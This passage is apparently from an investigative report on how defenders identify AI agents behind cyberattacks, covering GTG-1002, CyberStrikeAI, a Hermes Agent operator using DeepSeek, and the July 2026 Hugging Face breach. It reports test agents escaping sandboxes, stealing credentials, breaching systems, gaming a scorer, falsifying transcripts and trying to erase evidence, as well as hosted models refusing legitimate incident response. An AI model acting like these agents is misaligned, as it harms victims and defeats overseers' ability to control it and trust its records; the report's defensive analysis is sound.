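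Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the output was. Daniel Card, a security professional, called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

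LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any particular claim is false. Tentler's case for doubt is weaker now than it was in 2025, because later cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, have made the basic capability much easier to believe. Easterly's questions remain open, and Anthropic could answer many of them by publishing redacted logs. The company disclosed details that weakened its own story, including Claude's false reports and the small number of successful break-ins. That makes outright invention less likely, but it doesn't help anyone check the 80 to 90% figure.

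### Victims and MITRE's entry

Confirmation from a victim would be the most useful addition to the public record, because a victim could compare its own telemetry with Anthropic's account. SC Media noted in its coverage of the doubts that victims may need to finish their investigations before speaking. No organisation appears to have said publicly that it was a target, or that it detected the activity before Anthropic got in touch, though some may have detected it and kept quiet. On the public evidence, the provider detected this campaign, and it is unknown whether any victim recognised an AI agent in its network.

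The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods, adds no independent evidence. It sorts the campaign into 26 techniques and sub-techniques, all citing the same source. It names no victims and lists no indicators. Its attribution is more cautious than Anthropic's: it describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

MITRE also goes beyond Anthropic's report by classifying the group's servers as compromised infrastructure, a category for machines that attackers have taken over from someone else. Anthropic mentions only "dedicated penetration testing systems" and does not say that anyone but the attackers owned them.

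The entry is still useful to defenders because it turns Anthropic's narrative into a list of things to look for, such as scans across a company's network addresses, searches for credentials in configuration files and a new local account that nobody authorised. Human intruders do all of these too. The technique most specific to AI, obtaining access to Claude Code, took place outside the victims' networks.

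## CyberStrikeAI and Hermes Agent: attack tools identified from cloud logs and exposed files

Anthropic could study GTG-1002 because the group's prompts and commands passed through Anthropic's servers. Investigators outside the model companies don't see that traffic, but in 2026 several of them identified the AI tools used in attacks. Some found traces of the tools in the logs of victims' cloud accounts, and others read files that the attackers had left exposed on the internet.

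### A burst of calls in an AWS log

*56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, by the search and security software company Elastic, describes a 16-day intrusion into four Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts. The intrusion involved eight identities, the user and program logins that AWS attaches permissions to. Elastic links it to CyberStrikeAI, a platform that uses AI for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

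Elastic used logs from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account. Almost everything a customer does on AWS, from listing servers to creating a user, is a call to an API, the interface through which programs send requests. For each call, CloudTrail records the identity used, the time, the source network address, the action and its settings, and any error. It also records the user agent, a short text giving the calling program's name and version. AWS incident responders use these records to trace unauthorised access across accounts, among other things.

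CloudTrail doesn't record commands run inside a server, and by default it doesn't log reads of individual stored files. The caller can set the user agent to anything. An intruder using a stolen key appears under the key owner's name.

Fifty-six calls in 141 milliseconds is one every 2.5 milliseconds. A language model could not have chosen them one at a time, because each choice would need a round trip between harness and model, which normally takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. The calling program probably didn't wait for AWS to answer one call before it made the next.

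So a script made the 56 calls. It may have been part of CyberStrikeAI, a model may have written it and started it with a single command, or a person could have started it. CloudTrail would contain the same 56 lines in each case. Elastic's title calls this "an AI-run intrusion", which may well be right, but the 56 calls are not good evidence for it.

Better evidence would be signs of adaptation in the rest of the 16 days, such as a request for a role named in the previous result, or a new approach after AWS refused a request. Microsoft saw such adaptation in another case, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Microsoft tied an attack on an internet service provider to a copy of CyberStrikeAI that the attackers ran themselves. The attackers were querying subscriber records within seven minutes and had planted remote-control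 scripts on three more servers within 13 minutes. When those servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, the operation built a relay inside the network within minutes.

Microsoft still concluded only that AI had assisted with parts of the work. That caution seems right, because a skilled person with prepared scripts might also have done the work in 13 minutes. Microsoft found the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities.

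### What a burst rule catches

Elastic published two detections built to catch the AWS intrusion. It also has a general CloudTrail rule that raises an alert when one identity makes more than five different "discovery" calls within ten seconds through the AWS command-line tool. Discovery calls request information, such as a list of servers or users, and an intruder who has just arrived tends to make many of them. The rule counts only distinct calls, so a program that repeats one request all day does not set it off.

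A burst of 56 calls from a script would trigger this rule if a single identity made enough different discovery calls through the command-line tool. The rule might miss an agent whose model chose each call after reading the previous result. Steps averaged about eight seconds in a case that AWS recorded on a decoy, and at that pace an agent would make only one or two calls in any ten-second window.

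Many harmless programs produce the same kind of burst. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners among the likely false positives, and recommends checking whether the identity belongs to a documented automated process. Elastic rates the rule's severity as low. The rule can be used to identify automated activity, but not to determine whether a language model is involved.

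### Tools that label their own work

Some attack tools are easier to recognise because they leave labels. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz describe a campaign they tracked and named ARTEX-Harvester, after the open-source attack framework ARTEX. They link it with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026.

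The campaign's user agents contained the phrase "pentest-recon", and workspaces it created in victims' systems had names beginning with "pentest". The tool also numbered its tasks, and the numbers rose from one victim to the next, so two companies that found nearby numbers in their logs could suspect that the same running copy had attacked both. The operator's calls to AWS came from an unusual build of the Python library boto3, which gave McCarthy and Ramati another way to connect the attacks.

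Network addresses were much less useful because almost every request came from a different one. One target recorded more than 220 addresses. A list of addresses to search for, which critics of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 wanted, would have done little against this campaign.

Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. These traces disappear when someone changes the software, though, and ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions. One trace, the word "pentest", might also come from a legitimate penetration tester.

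Even a reliable label identifies only the harness. A harness can usually run on several models, so "pentest-recon" in a log is weak evidence of which one was choosing the actions. The label also doesn't identify the attacker, since anyone can download ARTEX. McCarthy and Ramati warn that several unrelated operators use it and that readers should not treat all ARTEX activity as one campaign.

### The exposed home directory

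The best public evidence of which model an attacker used came from a mistake by the attacker's agent. In July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to an AI agent running on Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the entire workspace.

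Unit 42 found settings for several AI tools, their keys for accessing models, attack scripts, target lists, a history of typed commands and Hermes Agent's session logs. Hermes Agent was set to use DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, through the company's own servers. The session logs recorded what the model wrote and which commands the harness ran.

A settings file shows which model someone meant to use, but not what the model did, which takes a session log. Among the other tools, the operator had set up OpenAI's Codex to use GPT-5.4, but Unit 42 recovered no chat logs and could report only signs of use. For Claude Code, it had ten log entries from three sessions, nearly all of them connection checks. Both tools also sent requests through another company's relay, which could have passed them to a different model from the one in the settings. The evidence for DeepSeek is stronger, both on which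 model was used and on what it did.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

#### The session of 7 May

In one logged session, a model chose targets. The agent received a task on 7 May 2026, and Unit 42 could not recover any further instructions from the operator. The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 copies online. It failed to break into them because they lacked a setting the attack needed. The model then wrote that the deployments were small, "exploitable probably 0", and decided to look for flaws in more widely used software.

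The agent compared ten families of products by how many copies were online and how much attention the published attack code for them had received. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, with 647,017 copies worldwide and 25,209 in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese addresses, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three out of date. The attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and none of the targets had one. The recovered log ends there, with no break-ins.

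The operator had more success working by hand. Across some 460 targets, Unit 42 confirmed that the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other servers, all through manual attacks. If Unit 42 had found only the settings files, it might easily have attributed those break-ins to DeepSeek.

Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That seems like an overestimate for a session that checked about 40 addresses, most of which didn't respond. The log is still strong evidence of how the agent chose targets, because it contains the model's reasons for dropping one target and choosing another, along with the commands that followed.

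#### What the targets could have seen

An organisation running one of the n8n servers would have logged a request for the server's version number and perhaps a few more for its forms. The owner of a Langflow instance would have seen a failed attack that used publicly available code. Ordinary scanners send similar requests, and nothing in these would have pointed to DeepSeek, because its replies went to the attacker's machine.

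The switch from Langflow to n8n was the clearest sign of a model at work. No single target could have noticed it, because the two products were running on different organisations' servers. A security company that collects telemetry from many customers might have seen the activity against both products, but a person who gave up on one and tried the other would have left much the same pattern.

The files also helped Unit 42 connect the workspace to two online aliases and to a person based in Zhuhai, in southern China. Unit 42 cites the operator's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained a program that collected news of software flaws and used DeepSeek to pick out the useful ones.

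### Other records from the attackers' side

McCarthy and Ramati report that ARTEX shipped with its control page open to the internet by default, and that the original password was often still in place. The search engine Censys found more than 1,400 exposed pages. In one case, the operator's leaked logs let McCarthy and Ramati describe an attack from both sides.

Recovered records also show how much a person was involved, which victims' logs rarely do. In the breach of Mexican government bodies using Claude Code and GPT-4.1, the operator sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response (Check Point Research, 2026). That is about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt, so the person was steering throughout. The 7 May session had one known instruction and was far closer to autonomous operation.

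Unit 42 has since published several more cases, and the evidence for AI is of different kinds:

- **Semiconductor, defence and civil society targets.** Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) names the harness as Cairn, another open-source framework. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) gives the totals as 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, with access or stolen data at ten. Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target. An investigator who starts from a victim's logs always knows the target, so it probably had records from the attackers' side.
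- **Telephone fraud and stolen databases.** Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), published in October, concerns someone who got around AI safety controls to steal passwords, copy databases and plan fraud over internet telephony. It again involves DeepSeek and Hermes Agent. Both are open to anyone, so the match with the July case doesn't show that the same person was behind them.
- **Ransomware.** In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker told negotiators that he had used leading AI models and agent frameworks. An extortionist has reasons to exaggerate, but there was other evidence: eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that he had an agent write an 80-page account of the weaknesses it exploited. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the case as "a human-directed intrusion" in which AI carried out delegated work.

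All these sources of evidence are more likely to expose careless or talkative attackers. If an operator locks the control page and keeps quiet, the defender has only the victim's telemetry, unless a decoy can get the harness to reveal itself, as Pasquini and colleagues attempt in *Say Shibboleth*.

### Do agents keep a regular rhythm?

If an attacker leaves no labels or files, timing is one of the few clues left, but practitioners disagree about what to look for. trackr.live's *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation* argues that people work in irregular bursts while an agent "produces a metronome", with less than a second between actions and little variation. Ballmer (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Attacks*, a blog post for the security company LimaCharlie, attributes the regular rhythm to ordinary scripts. In Ballmer's account, agents are "fast but not metronomic", acting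 faster than people but pausing irregularly because the model has to process what it has found.

Neither piece presents measurements. A defender who relied on the wrong one would build a detector that flags scripts but misses agents, so both are worth checking against the few figures available.

*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from AWS's network of decoys. One decoy offered invented tools of the kind that AI models use, including one that seemed to hand out passwords for cloud accounts. A visitor picked that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tried the fake passwords and opened a second connection.

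| Record | Events | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic's AWS intrusion | 56 calls in 141 milliseconds | 2.5 milliseconds |
| A confirmed agent on Palisade's honeypot | Replies to the server | 1.6 seconds |
| AWS's decoy | 94 actions in 12.7 minutes | 8.1 seconds |

The averages differ by a factor of about 3,000, largely because they measure different things. Elastic's figure covers a script's output, while the other two include the time a visitor spent deciding. Both of those exceed the one second that trackr.live expects.

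An average can't show whether the gaps between actions were regular, but the AWS case includes some timing detail. The visitor averaged one or two actions every ten seconds, but took at least three in the first ten, including one after about a third of a second. Its pace therefore varied, as Ballmer would predict. However, this is a single session, and a script searching for the word "credentials" might also act that quickly.

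Both descriptions could be right about different parts of an attack. When an agent starts a scan, the scanner sends requests at a steady machine pace. When the scan ends, the harness returns the results to the model, which takes a variable time to respond, depending on how much it has to read and write. The victim's log would then contain bursts of evenly spaced requests separated by irregular gaps. The time between individual requests would mostly reflect the scanner's pace. To measure the model's response time, a defender would have to group the requests by command and measure the gaps between groups.

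Irregular gaps can also come from a person, or from a script waiting for a slow server. To settle the dispute, someone would need to match the time of every request in a victim's log with the harness's record of when the model was working. Files like those Unit 42 recovered could make this possible.

Even then, ordinary logs might not record times accurately enough for the method. trackr.live points out that computers' clocks drift apart, and that some systems send records in batches that are timestamped only on arrival. Either problem can create a regular rhythm in the logs or destroy one.

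### A ledger of 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public online ledger of cases like these. It collects published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023, drawn from 240 sources. Five were from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026.

Each entry has a grade for the evidence that AI was involved:

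| Grade | Attacks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts or provider records |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as code that a model appears to have written |
| Suspected | 33 | The evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim |

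In the ledger, "confirmed" refers to the use of AI of any kind. Many entries are not intrusions by agents, such as frauds that used a cloned voice or a faked video call. AI only assisted a person in 197 of the 289 attacks, acted semi-autonomously in 67, and acted on its own in 25.

The ledger lists a model for 119 attacks, or 41%. In many of these cases the provider itself reported the misuse and knew from the start which model was involved, so the 41% doesn't measure the success rate of any identification method. Only 57 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers, so for most entries readers have to trust a single organisation's account, as with GTG-1002.

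AI did a substantial part of the work in 13 of 80 attacks in 2025 and in 79 of 177 in 2026. Some of that increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. Unit 42 has warned that demand for stories about AI makes such campaigns look more common in media coverage than they are. In late November 2026, McCarthy and Ramati described explosive growth. They reported that 20 more incidents had been disclosed in about three weeks, and that requests for help to Wiz's response team had tripled. Requests for help depend less on press coverage than published reports do, so publicity probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

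The ledger states that it counts what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". The cases it misses are hard to estimate from the overlap between sources. If one survey finds *A* cases, an independent survey finds *B*, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is *AB*/*m*, provided that each case has the same chance of appearing in a given survey. But security firms read each other's reports and concentrate on striking cases, and an intrusion that nobody recognises as the work of an AI has no chance of appearing in any survey. If Hermes Agent had started its file server in a separate folder, the owners of those n8n servers would have had no reason to report the requests of 7 May as anything but routine scanning.

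## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an agent detected but not identified by its victim

Hugging Face is one of the few victims known to have recognised an AI agent in its own network. In July 2026 it detected an intruder in its production systems, concluded within days that the intruder was an autonomous agent, and announced this. It could not tell which model the agent used or who was running it. OpenAI revealed that its own agents had broken in during a test of their hacking ability.

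Both companies later published detailed accounts, and outside researchers read the agents' transcripts. Outsiders can therefore compare what the victim saw with what the agents did, which they cannot do for GTG-1002.

### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate them from other systems. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to leave each other messages. On 8 July they exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

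On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset, which made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its passwords. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

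Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

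### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and writes that this system flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. At that point it had detected an intrusion, but not necessarily an agent. Elastic has since matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that already existed. Those rules detect behaviour such as stealing passwords from a server, so a person attacking the same way could have triggered them too.

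The first command ran on a Saturday, and the last recorded action came 46 hours later, on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over a log of the attack to find out what the intruder had done. Its technical timeline of 27 July, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face took these from the agent's logs on a "code sandbox", a machine for running programs. This was probably the sandbox that OpenAI's agents had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal. As in Unit 42's Hermes Agent case, much of the best evidence came from a machine the attacker had been using, which most victims never get to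 see.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day. The busiest was 11 July, with 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. Over the whole period, the average was one every 22 seconds. A few people working together could keep up that pace for an afternoon, though hardly for four and a half days, so it points to automation but not necessarily to a model.

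Hugging Face's statement of 16 July gives three more specific reasons for blaming an agent:

- **Short-lived machines.** The actions came from a swarm of sandboxes that each existed only briefly. This also points to automation, but botnets can spread their work across many machines too.
- **Moving control channels.** The intruder sent orders to the compromised servers through public web services and moved from one service to another without apparent human help. Conventional malware can do this if its author has planned for it.
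- **The harness.** The software appeared to be built on an agentic harness for security research. This is the strongest of the three, because such a harness exists to let a language model choose the actions.

The intruder also seemed to be exploring. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do. A careful human might explore the same way, so this is weaker evidence of a model than the harness is.

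Timing alone could have misled a defender. The agents left a script on the compromised servers that checked for new orders every five seconds. Such a steady rhythm is typical of agents according to trackr.live, and of scripts according to Ballmer. Here a script produced it, and the model's decisions were in the orders the script collected. The agents posted those orders in a public dataset on Hugging Face, so the script was only contacting the company's own website.

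Hugging Face also wrote that its analysis separated real damage from "decoy activity". OpenAI's report describes no decoys. Hundreds of agents trying different routes at once could have looked like a deliberate attempt to distract the defenders.

### Why the evidence did not name a model

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules. The log contained the agents' commands and their results, but a command looks the same regardless of which model wrote it or where that model runs. The traffic between the harness and the model's servers would have identified the model, but it stayed inside OpenAI.

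The developer was running its own models with the usual safeguards off, so nobody had needed to jailbreak them. Hugging Face had suggested either a jailbroken model or an open-weight one, and both suggestions were wrong. Unrestricted behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an attacker is using an open-weight model.

Comparing the intruder's style with that of known models would probably not have helped either. Most of the agents ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI had used, so outsiders had no samples of its behaviour, and a closed-set method would have had to name some other model. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but customers normally use it with different instructions and more safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This suggests that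 samples from the public product could have been a poor match for the same model in the test.

Hugging Face had some clues to who was running the agents. METR reports that Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's investigators also found the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory system. OpenAI doesn't say when they found it or whether they recognised it.

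OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers had legitimate reasons to contact the site. The agents also sent many of their requests through other companies' services, including the Modal sandbox and a website that takes screenshots of web pages. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

### Matching the credentials

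OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, but at the time nothing connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion.

While investigating, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on a service run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials in its response to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when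 it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

OpenAI writes more cautiously that the shared credentials made it "possible" the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported finding the Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

Each match has another possible explanation:

| What both companies had found | How it might have appeared in both investigations without a shared attacker |
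|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Two intruders could have found the same credentials if someone had exposed them publicly |
| The Organization 1 account | Its password had leaked onto a public website, so anyone could have used the account |
| The Artifactory hostname | OpenAI might have used Hugging Face for legitimate work through the same system |

The credentials, the storage account and the trace of OpenAI's server are much stronger evidence together than separately, because an unrelated intruder would have had to take the same credentials, use the same account and leave the same trace. The credentials would be strong evidence on their own if they came from inside Hugging Face's production systems, where few people could have obtained them. OpenAI's report doesn't specify whether the two revoked credentials came from there.

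Credentials are useful for this kind of matching because they are usually long random strings, which two companies are very unlikely to hold by coincidence. If an intruder relays a request through other machines, the victim sees a different address, but the password or access token must still arrive intact to work. The victim can therefore compare a credential in its own logs with one in the attacker's files.

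The companies first established whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI then used its own records to work out which models had done what, so the companies did not need to recognise the model's style. A defender using fingerprints would work in the opposite order, identifying the model first and then looking for the provider and the customer.

The match also depended on luck. Hugging Face had the revoked credentials but no clear reason to ask OpenAI about them. OpenAI had the agents' files but began looking only after the alert of 19 July, and the activity that triggered it was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone that day, the two companies might have taken much longer to share what they had found.

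#### Motive and responsibility

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, but the METR and Redwood researchers think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The researchers say they did not check these classifications carefully.

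The intruder had taken credentials, source code and private data, which could easily have looked to Hugging Face like espionage or ordinary theft. The company reported the incident to law enforcement. The stolen data also included files from CyberGym, another test of AI hacking that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. An investigator who noticed these files might have suspected that someone was trying to cheat on such a test, but would have had little reason to suspect the AI agent being tested.

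### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity throughout, yet the victim noticed the intrusion first. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access, so they rebuilt the system and blocked the flaws they had identified. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

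OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. The company has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it says the new monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is OpenAI's own, and the company made it when it already knew what to look for. Other AI companies reviewed their own logs after the incident.

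#### Activity in May

Agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for vulnerabilities as early as May, two months before the break-in, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story published on 16 September. The story attributes the finding to researchers who reviewed the activity. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) adds that the agents used two accounts to send malformed files to the site's servers.

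OpenAI's technical report describes the May activity first-hand. On 13 May an agent in a training exercise needed a missing file and searched for it on Hugging Face with a user's publicly exposed access token. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's app-hosting service. They then set up a second relay through another user's account. OpenAI does not mention malformed files or describe the activity as a search for vulnerabilities, so its account only partly supports the September reports.

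OpenAI's report only partly explains why this activity led to no wider response. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but it does not say why this one didn't. Some of the agents also had approved internet access through a monitored service, so a visit to Hugging Face would not in itself have looked like an escape.

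Hugging Face would have had even less to notice. The tokens were valid, and its users create repositories, set up apps and request access to datasets all the time. Malformed files are more suspicious, but a site that accepts uploads from the public probably receives many broken ones.

OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion, which came from a different research project. The two may still be indirectly linked, because the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions.

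### When hosted models refuse to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. The providers' safety systems blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face writes that these systems "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

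Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of days. It does not name the providers that refused. If OpenAI was among them, Hugging Face was sending OpenAI evidence of an attack by OpenAI's agents.

METR's researchers ran into the same obstacle, even though they were working at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. OpenAI then gave them access without those safeguards, and METR calls this access crucial to the work.

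Providers cannot solve this by helping anyone who claims to be investigating an attack. The operators of GTG-1002 got around Claude's refusals by posing as security firms, and attackers could pose as incident responders just as easily. A request to explain a malicious program may be worded the same whether it comes from the victim or from someone who wants to reuse it.

Providers can instead check who is asking. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the incident. Such access is most useful when arranged before an attack, since an identity check during one could delay help when the company most needs it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

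Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run on one's own computers. This avoids refusals and the need to share sensitive data, but many smaller companies lack the hardware or staff. Hugging Face adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

AI analysis also needs checking. In METR's review, one AI agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A fast reconstruction can therefore contain errors that people take some time to notice. METR used a different model from Hugging Face, though, so its experience doesn't show that Hugging Face's timeline contains similar errors.

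### Falsified transcripts

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment for the review, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

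The researchers found that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. The agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success in ExploitGym, but they wrongly expected OpenAI's scorer to check their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating.

To fool the imagined check, some agents broke out of their sandboxes and replaced part of the system that ran their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

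At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain clear evidence of such substitutions. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the steps for setting them up were still visible. The real number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one transcript that the researchers knew contained a substitution, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

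OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems to conflict with METR's finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it read. The two may have examined different logs, or may mean different things by an altered log. A transcript can accurately record the command a model sent and the reply it received, yet misrepresent what the computer did in between.

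This also matters in ordinary investigations, because a customer who uses a hosted model often runs the harness on his own machine. He can then change a command's output before sending it back to the provider, without having to break out of anything. The provider's own servers generate the model's text, so the provider's log is better evidence of what the model wrote than of what happened when the harness ran the command.

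The victim's records can fill that gap. If a provider's log contains a stolen password and the victim confirms it is real, the customer can't have made it up. If the victim's log also contains a login with that password, investigators have evidence that someone used it. The matching credentials in the Hugging Face case were valuable partly because the agents could not have invented them.

#### Missing and uncertain records

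Some agents also tried to erase evidence that they had cheated. The researchers found no case of an agent successfully deleting transcript records in the period they examined, which ended on 13 July. But on 19 July agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and METR studied a copy of the message board from the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

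Similar caution applies to Hugging Face's action log. If it came from the Modal sandbox, agents had full control of the machine that held it, and an intruder with that much control can usually edit or delete logs. Records from the servers that the agents attacked would help check the log's accuracy.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, often because the agents' sandboxes had reset. The transcripts included start and end times for each agent but not for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Anyone trying to match a victim's log to these transcripts would have done better to search for credentials or distinctive text than to compare times.

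Even the agents had trouble telling who had written what. Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. At least 19 agents posted keys, and the researchers counted 429 signed messages. The signatures could not show who first claimed a name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. The researchers determined who wrote the messages by tracing them to the transcripts of the agents that had sent them.

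They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, the model summarised an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the model was lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

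## Experiments that identify a model from its commands, clicks and timing

Hugging Face had a detailed log of its intruder's actions, but the log didn't include the name of the model that chose them. In 2026 several research groups tested whether they could identify a model by its habits in that kind of record. They gave known models the same tasks many times, recorded what each one did, and trained a program to tell which model had produced each recording.

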